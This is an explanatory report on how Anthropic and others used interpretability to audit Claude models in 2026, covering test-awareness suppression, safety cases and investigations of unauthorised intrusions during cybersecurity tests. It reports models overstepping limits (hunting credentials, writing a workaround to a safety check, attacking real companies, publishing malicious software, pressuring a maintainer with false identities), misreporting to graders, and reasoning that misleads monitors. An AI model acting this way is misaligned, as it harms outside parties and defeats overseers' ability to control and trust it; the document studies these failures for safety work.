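In Anthropic's automated audits, where one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above unsteered Opus 4.5's but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. The other awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Most of the increase came from cooperation with human misuse and harmful standing instructions, with smaller increases in power-seeking and unprompted deception.

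Other results barely changed. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. The same was true in tests of flattery and of willingness to mislead a user. Suppression also left scores on two biology tasks unchanged, which gave no evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose.

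The near-zero rate of blackmail is weak evidence of what the steered model would do if it thought the scenario was real, because it often still seemed to recognise the test. Researchers used an activation oracle to interpret 50 randomly chosen tokens from each of the steered model's answers, and another model checked the interpretations for signs of awareness that it was being tested. Steering had almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test. It had also reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate was still fairly high. A fall in explicit mentions is therefore a poor measure of whether steering has suppressed the model's awareness.

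Anthropic offered two interpretations of the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 might help real users do harm more often than the tests suggested. Alternatively, the model might recognise harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real ones. Only the first interpretation calls for stronger safeguards. One way to choose between them would be to test whether suppression also makes the model more cooperative with recorded harmful requests from real users.

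Anthropic reported some increases in misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6, such as a greater ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to act without permission. It said that none was large enough to affect its deployment assessment, and it released the model.

### Faults that internal readings helped to explain

The natural language autoencoder was more useful for explaining particular faults in Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have prompted the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the verbaliser's text before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne".

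The researchers saw the same thing in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The verbaliser's text mentioned the eventual language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's native language as something other than English. From this white-box evidence, the researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

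Another fault looked like dishonesty. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to mislead. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, also found that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's. The omission was still a fault, because the instructions told the model to report results accurately, but it calls for a different remedy than a deliberate lie would.

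The team also used the tool to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They examined 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the tool's text for any of them referred to being evaluated. AI Beat (2026), a secondary account, gives rates of 16–26% in evaluation samples and under 1% in real use. A rule that needs only one hit in 50 could easily produce false alarms, but the low rate in real use implies fewer than about one per 5,000 tokens on that kind of text, if errors at different tokens are independent.

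Evaluation transcripts might still differ from real traffic in ways that make the tool's output misleading. For example, the verbaliser sometimes named a well-known coding benchmark when tested on it, which may show only that the model recognised the format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and the measured awareness fell, as expected. This makes the measure more credible as a guide to which tests look artificial, but it cannot show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

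### Mythos Preview and actions that cross a line

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search for problems during training as well as to investigate them afterwards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers chose features related to concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They periodically sampled training transcripts and selected those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying transcripts.

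In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, and a test that checked only the result might have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, when the model represented doing so as wrong, might encourage it to disregard other instructions.

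Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by examining model internals, but it never used the features themselves as a training signal. This is a sensible precaution, because a model rewarded for keeping a guilt feature inactive might learn to continue the same behaviour without activating the feature.

Researchers also used evidence from model internals to study reckless actions by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When the user insisted that it had managed before, it searched the file system for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during this attempt, and the verbaliser's text described it as a risky long shot. In another case, an automated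 safety check blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then wrote a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although neither appeared in the text.

Anthropic summarises such evidence as showing some awareness that the actions were unsafe or broke rules. The individual cases support a slightly weaker claim. In the credentials case, the company found no clear evidence that the model represented its actions as explicitly wrong. In the permissions case, the verbaliser's text described the workaround as legitimate, so the secrecy features may have represented getting round a check without representing it as wrong. "Transgressive" could describe either representation, and a developer who wants to fix the behaviour needs to know which one the model has.

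In steering experiments, the researchers cut real coding transcripts off just before a destructive step, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete, and had the model continue from there. Adding patterns for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Even without steering, the same patterns differed in the expected direction before destructive steps compared with harmless ones, so the effects are less likely to be artefacts of the intervention.

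Amplifying the features for transgression itself encouraged the behaviour in some contexts and made the model more cautious in others. These features may help detect transgression, but a developer could not rely on amplifying them to prevent it.

Anthropic believes that reckless actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version. It still did not consider them completely absent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from interpretability. Anthropic had some success tracing the behaviour to training data that rewarded it, but had difficulty explaining the effects of training through more general internal mechanisms.

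In a training task that prohibited macros, the model used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbaliser's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Rathod (2026) reports that white-box analysis found that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to remain confident in the behavioural results.

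Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, since a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The company attributes its decision to withhold the model from general release largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, rather than to the white-box findings. Concern about the model's capabilities also led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use.

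### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version that applied to Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and another team criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided that the model needed AI Safety Level 3, one of the policy's packages of safeguards. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores on autonomous AI research had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the need for level 4, so the decision on that capability rested mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of employees.

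Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model whose card followed it. Anthropic says that under the new process it must still state whether a model has crossed listed capability thresholds, but those thresholds are no longer tied to safety levels. The process relies more on regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from all of Anthropic's models based on their capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model's "capabilities and propensities" change the analysis. Experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

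The evidence Anthropic lists for this process consists of automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, attempts by outside experts to elicit harmful abilities, and other outside assessments. The list does not include interpretability, although the word "propensities" could cover it, because a suppression test concerns what a model tends to do. The process as described does not require Anthropic to run such a test or state in advance which result would count against a release.

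The most restrictive release decision in these cards was to withhold Mythos Preview, and Anthropic states that the policy's requirements were not the reason.

### The dispute over Opus 4.8

Anthropic kept the white-box analyses in its cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By Opus 4.7, monitoring internal features had become a routine part of the assessment, and the card introduced it with a reference to the Mythos Preview card. Meanwhile, the models were getting better at recognising tests. When the UK AI Security Institute asked them to tell evaluations from real deployment data, Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time and Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time.

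Suppressing Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested moderately increased cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning and omission of important information. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

A published critique of the card argues that several of its reassuring conclusions go further than the evidence, though it praises Anthropic's openness and does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning included speculation about pleasing a grader, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The activation verbaliser found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs of exploiting it in about 0.5%. The critique's first objection is that, on the 0.5% figure, people who read only the chain of thought would miss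 most of the problem. It concedes that the comparison is loose, because the 0.5% varies with the prompt and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless.

The second objection is about evaluation awareness. Either some of the honesty measured in tests depends on the model thinking that someone is watching, as Anthropic's reading implies, or the suppression test does not measure what it is supposed to. One meaningless control vector reduced talk of testing about as much as the real vectors did, which adds to the doubt about the suppression test.

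The first half of this dilemma is stronger. The control result shows again that a model's talk of testing is a poor measure of whether suppression worked, but it would undermine the behavioural finding only if the control had also increased misbehaviour. If Anthropic's reading is right, the company should still give readers an estimate of how much less honest the model is with real users.

Third, the critique points out that Claude models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored the new model's adherence to Anthropic's written principles, and a version of Opus 4.7 helped to run the automated audits. Models from one family may miss the same errors. Anthropic had tested whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's, but a judge can pass that test and still overlook errors it would make itself. White-box evidence does not entirely avoid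 the problem, because the verbaliser begins as a copy of the model under study and another Claude model usually grades its text.

The card partly addresses these concerns. Opus 4.8 was poor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, which makes deliberate concealment there less likely, but this finding doesn't cover reasoning the model doesn't write out. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also ran evaluations, so Anthropic did not rely only on Claude's judgement.

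The critique also objects that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and that a model below the new threshold might still have crossed the old one. Anthropic had said in the Mythos Preview card that it would probably revise the wording, because a literal reading covered any model that made researchers working on such weapons generally more productive. That earlier statement is a fair reply to any suspicion that the company changed the rule to suit Opus 4.8, but it does not show that the model would have stayed below the original threshold.

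Anthropic issued no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. This follows the policy's rule, which depends on capability, but the rule is weak because equally capable models can differ in honesty or recklessness, the differences that white-box tests check for. Anthropic did update its alignment risk assessment for Opus 4.8, but requiring an update whenever propensities changed would make internal evidence a more dependable part of the process.

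### Comparison with OpenAI and Google

The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, discussed in the previous section, concern behaviour and written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it needs audits that go beyond the chain of thought, and Anthropic's suppression tests are an early attempt at this kind of audit.

Google's most detailed evidence from Gemini's activations comes from the misuse probes described earlier, which concern users' intentions rather than the model's. Google investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown using the chain of thought and edited prompts rather than activations. These differences would make it hard for a buyer or regulator to rank the three companies' models. A developer that looks for unspoken awareness will report more of it than one that does not, and a rule that penalised high figures would discourage companies from looking.

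### Mythos 5 and the change in the risk rating

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goals. This time it stated with little qualification that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about graders, some of it unspoken, and introduced more detailed ways to measure them. Its overall judgement still relied heavily on the model's behaviour, which was roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8's and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview's.

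In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it had found in the models' activations.

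## Investigating the unauthorised intrusions of 2026

Those disclosures began on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic announced that three Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during cybersecurity tests. Investigators of such an incident can read what the model did and wrote, but they cannot establish from this alone why it acted, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Anthropic therefore also examined the models' activations, and published enough detail to show how much this added.

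### From a configuration error to a fault in the models

In each test, the model had to find a piece of data, known as a flag, on a simulated network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and attacked it despite recognising that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and withdrew after recognising the name of a real company.

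Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this account, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because the prompts described the models as offline. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. But the same disclosure contained evidence for a more worrying interpretation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

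In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still blamed weak operational security, but it also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It published the full evidence on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also conceded that its July account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic was still carrying out its interpretability analyses when it published the August post, so it had identified both faults, at least provisionally, before it reported any results from activations.

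### What the transcripts contained

The July review covered 141,006 test runs, but the AI agent that carried out the search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing comparably serious.

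To test for bias, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% of them that way, treated 72% as part of a simulation, and ignored the question for the remaining 27%. For the internal research model, while it was investigating whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% in context.

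Some of this gap is reasonable, since the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. But a sensible reader would have dropped that assumption before long. Someone who is 99% sure of being in a simulation needs only seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely on the real internet, to bring the odds from 99 to 1 down to

99 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.77 to 1,

which is a probability of about 44%. Mythos 5 saw far more evidence than that over nearly 1,900 actions.

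Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250, the rate was about 15%. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the acknowledgement rate from 13% to 27%. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible risk of harm, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

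### Repeated runs and edited prompts

A transcript records only one course of events. By restarting the model many times from the same point, researchers can find out whether what happened was typical. These reruns undermined the most reassuring result from July. From the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company, it stood down within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent chance of that size, it would stop within 500 actions with probability

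1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.94.

If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers then changed what the model had just read, or the first words of its reasoning, to see what its behaviour depended on.

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Says the target may be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%; still acts in about 45% |
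| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the connection reaches the public internet | Never publishes by the original route; looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems are in scope | Stops in 90% if the reminder comes last, and in 40% if it comes three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | Stands down in 100% |
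| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is an established business | Acts against the company in 67%, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access is not permitted | Acts in 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | Acts in 0% |

These are influence findings, although the researchers edited text rather than activations. They also distinguish two faults that look alike in the transcripts. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of that did not change its behaviour, but telling it that it lacked permission did. Mythos 5 registered the signs that its target was real but continued unless the evidence was unmistakable.

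The reruns start partway through an attack and may exaggerate how readily a model would begin one, so Anthropic also built simulated versions of the test that ran from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after concluding, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates are hard to apply to the real world.

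### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, to check whether Mythos 5 represented unstated doubts about what it was writing. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. A strong resemblance to the average for "perhaps" suggests that the model is representing uncertainty, even if it does not write the word.

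In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words of uncertainty scored high at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. Even if hidden doubt explained the whole difference, it would affect only about one position in 30. The natural language autoencoder's verbaliser produced text describing something as real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, although Mythos 5 had written nothing of the kind nearby.

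That 19% is hard to interpret because Anthropic reports no matching rate for a model that has no such doubts. Suppose the tool reads 100 tokens per action and mentions reality by mistake on only 0.2% of them. It would then flag

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of all actions, if the mistakes were independent. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one of the published examples, the verbaliser's text called a payment page real after it had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked.

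The tools also produced signs of rationalisation. Mythos 5 gave 2,430 answers saying that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. For 103 of them (4%), at least three of five verbaliser readings mentioned building a justification or something similar. But the model was writing a justification, so the verbaliser may simply have described the answer. For the internal research model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on, and no reliable signal in answers in which it chose to stop. This difference could have the same explanation, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing. Anthropic also does not give the number of answers in which the model stopped. At a rate of 10 in 210, there would have to be about 60 such answers before finding no signal in any of them became surprising.

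These findings show only that the representations were present. Anthropic reports no experiment in which it suppressed or strengthened a representation of reality and then checked whether the model still attacked. Such an experiment would be a natural next step, ideally after measuring how often the verbaliser mentions reality when a model has good reason to think it is in a simulation. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. Its researchers most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

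Investigators could therefore have established both faults in the revised diagnosis without examining the model's internals. The comparison of evidence in and out of context supports the finding of biased reasoning, and the edited reruns support the finding of recklessness. Only the claim that Mythos 5's private state may have differed from what it wrote depends substantially on activations. The model's contradictory answers and its greater frankness in "private" notes also give that claim some behavioural support.

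Interpretability research should still try to establish whether the model sincerely believed its written claim that everything was simulated. A model that honestly misreads evidence needs to get better at weighing it, while one that knows the truth and writes something else makes its chain of thought unreliable in general. Either way, written reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran an internal monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of actions, because the monitor, itself a Claude model, accepted the simulation claim. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm. Developers should therefore probably run monitors both with and without the reasoning, whatever the activations eventually reveal about sincerity.

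Probes were better at detection than the other tools were at explanation. The probe classifiers that help guard Anthropic's released models against cyber misuse flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main transcripts. But these probes respond to hacking in general, which the tests required. Many of the flags came before the model had reached the internet, so acting on them would have prevented the intrusions by stopping the tests.

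### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the second case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access during its own cybersecurity tests in July. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%).

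In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record reported that the institute also accepted that its choices in designing the test had partly made the incident possible. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed, alongside one by Anthropic.

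*Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, summarises AISI's findings. Mythos 5 continued its attacks despite clear evidence that its targets were real and unconnected with the test. Stating explicitly that a real person was involved did not lower the rate of attacks. The model sometimes acknowledged that an action would be harmful and took it anyway, and it often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. AISI warns that such reasoning can make dangerous actions look harmless to anyone monitoring it.

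Transcripts and altered reruns are enough to support all these findings. The findings strengthen the September diagnosis, because the same model showed the same faults in a test that another organisation had designed. They also cast doubt on one hopeful result from Anthropic's reruns, in which an unmistakable statement that the internet was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software. The two statements differed in content, and perhaps in where they appeared. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost more than half its effect within three turns, so a model's immediate response to a warning is a poor guide to its behaviour over a long task.

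### The outside reports on OpenAI's agents

Anthropic had begun its July review because of a larger incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a closed environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave access to METR and to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and both published reports in August.

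OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR then urged companies to investigate in depth what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour in the most serious incidents, and how training and deployment had produced them. Its own investigation of OpenAI's agents covered their behaviour and reasoning, which investigators can study from records of actions, messages and written reasoning without examining activations.

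To the extent that a conclusion about motive relies on what the agents wrote in such records, it has the same weakness as Anthropic's July account. The conclusion is probably somewhat safer when agents coordinate through messages, because they need to understand one another, which leaves less room for misleading statements. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single model worked alone, so the company's investigators had no such messages to compare with the model's reasoning.

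Anthropic investigated the source of such behaviour in another way, by building a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and running its own models in it. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce similar behaviour, which neither a transcript nor an activation reading can show by itself. It does not establish what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

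### What depends on the diagnosis

The July diagnosis was incomplete, so better containment was only part of the remedy. To improve containment, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and asked its partners to check before each test that the environment is sealed. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that might turn out to be false. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

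A fault in the model can reappear in other kinds of tasks. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its environment in about 60% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. This gap suggests a difference in training, and Anthropic found evidence for one contributing cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later comparison, a copy trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause. This evidence came from comparing trained models, without examining their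 internals.

Deciding whether to delay a release is harder, because it depends on how often the fault would appear in ordinary use. Anthropic considers the fault unlikely to appear there and expects the safeguards on released models to help. It also acknowledges that its audit before the release of Mythos 5, which included white-box tests, did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since made scenarios based on the incidents a standard part of its pre-release tests. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that the system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in public software registries.

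The diagnosis also affects which rules seem necessary. A legislator who had read only the July account would have had good reason to regulate test environments and the contractors who build them. The September account is a reason to ask about training too, and about monitors that accept a model's own explanation. Anthropic says it published the first account before completing its analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure is worth keeping, but a first notice to a government should separate what happened from what the model supposedly believed, and mark the latter as provisional. Officials should be equally cautious about a statement such as "the activations show that the model knew", since Anthropic's results do not support anything so definite.

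METR's independent investigation could test the revised diagnosis. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

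In July, Anthropic said that the review it was discussing with METR would include "sampling access" to the models, meaning that METR could run them and collect their answers. METR could then repeat the edited reruns to check the evidence for recklessness and much of the evidence for bias, but it could not examine the activations. Unless METR has obtained more access than Anthropic has described, it would have to rely on the company's own researchers to check whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation.

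## Interpretability as a premise in a safety case

Anthropic's investigators were explaining attacks that had already happened. Whoever writes a safety case has to argue in advance that no such attack will happen, so the argument may depend far more on a claim about the model's internals. In 2024 Anthropic worked out what support such a claim would need. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases before continuing their most advanced training runs.

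### How the argument fits together

Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case's argument to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe for fifty employees to use on a sealed network does not cover the same model on the public internet. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including training it.

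A safety case starts with a top claim, for instance that employees can use a model for coding with an acceptably low risk of sabotage, and divides it into sub-claims that would together establish it. Each sub-claim rests on evidence and on an assumption that links the evidence to the sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot sabotage code without raising an alarm | The monitor's catch rate in staged sabotage attempts | Real attempts would resemble the staged ones |
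| The model behaves at work as it does in tests | Suppressing "being tested" patterns leaves its behaviour unchanged | Suppression removes the awareness |
| Staff respond to alarms in time | Records of drills | Real alarms are no more frequent than those in the drills |

If the top claim needs all three sub-claims and each has, say, a 5% chance of being false, the argument has up to a 15% chance of failing. The assumptions usually deserve the closest reading, because a developer can measure precisely how often a monitor catches staged sabotage without knowing whether real sabotage would look similar.

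### Anthropic's argument of 2024

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic imagined a developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do much harm. (ASL-4 is AI Safety Level 4, which the company had not yet defined.) The developer's tests cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, sabotage the developer's work, behave differently when tested, or undermine the systems that oversee it. The last two possibilities make the problem circular, since the model might manipulate the tests meant to clear it. Anthropic sketched three hypothetical arguments for this situation, said that none fully succeeded, and made no commitment to use them.

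The first argument rests on mechanistic interpretability. The developer would have to find features that activate whenever the model reasons towards sabotage, and rarely otherwise. It would train sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer and list relevant concepts, such as deception and secret agendas. A model too weak to pose a sabotage threat would label the features. Researchers would also note which features respond when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They would then sort the candidates by hand into features of moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan.

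The session ends if a feature of high concern activates during use. If such features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The safety case needs a separate step to address evaluation awareness. Researchers run each test twice, introducing it once as an unmonitored conversation with a real person and once as a test. Each time, they steer truth-related features so that the model treats the introduction as true. A model that hides its abilities from testers should do better when it believes nobody is testing it. The argument therefore holds only if the model scores no better in the supposedly unmonitored version and never takes an opportunity to misbehave there.

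Anthropic also described how the developer would check its tools. The developer would apply them to three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. Features of concern would have to activate in every instance of misbehaviour and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off would also have to prevent the misbehaviour, which is an influence finding in the terms used earlier. A red team that knows the procedure, but not the particular features, would then try to build a misaligned model that escapes detection. The team would have to give a plausible account of how ordinary training could produce such a model.

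A dictionary of features might simply lack the one that matters. To address this, the developer would estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, n_b, and how many an autoencoder needs to learn the corresponding feature, n_f. If the autoencoder trains on a share f of the model's original data, it will see about f × n_b of the backdoor's examples, so the developer needs

f ≥ n_f / n_b.

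If planting a backdoor took 250 examples and learning its feature took 50 (both figures are invented), the autoencoder would need at least a fifth of the data. If learning the feature took 300 examples, even the whole dataset would be too small. The reasoning also assumes that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than naturally arising misalignment, so that a dictionary good enough for the first is good enough for the second.

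### The assumptions that carry it

Anthropic needed only that harmful reasoning would reliably activate the features. This is a weaker condition than requiring the features to describe the model's computation correctly, which Anthropic did not assume, but it is still demanding. A feature for harmful intent will probably also activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Five false alarms in ten million sessions, or one in two million, might already count as a handful. By comparison, the misuse classifiers that Anthropic ran in December 2025 flagged about one exchange in 2,000, although some of those flags may have been correct.

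The features must also keep their meaning, which could change with further training or during a long conversation in which the model develops new ways of representing its plans. Steering must make the model treat its situation as real without producing activations so unusual that the model detects them or behaves abnormally. The model must also never learn to avoid the features, so Anthropic ruled out using them in training.

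Most of the other evidence depends on the model organisms. If real misalignment arises by a different mechanism, the developer will have shown only that it can detect the kinds of misalignment its own staff know how to create.

### What developers have tried since

The ban on training against features is the part Anthropic has followed most closely, as its work on Mythos Preview showed. Fixing problems found through features may still create a weaker form of the same pressure, because developers are more likely to keep fixes that leave those features inactive.

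Anthropic's suppression tests resemble the step in the argument that addresses evaluation awareness, but the tests on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did not give the clean result the argument requires. The auditing games correspond to the contest with the red team, but investigators in those games often missed the planted flaw. Anthropic does not appear to have published the experiment on missing features, or to have deployed a monitor that withdraws a model when a few features activate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has also changed since 2024 and no longer ties capability thresholds to the safety levels for which it wrote the sketches.

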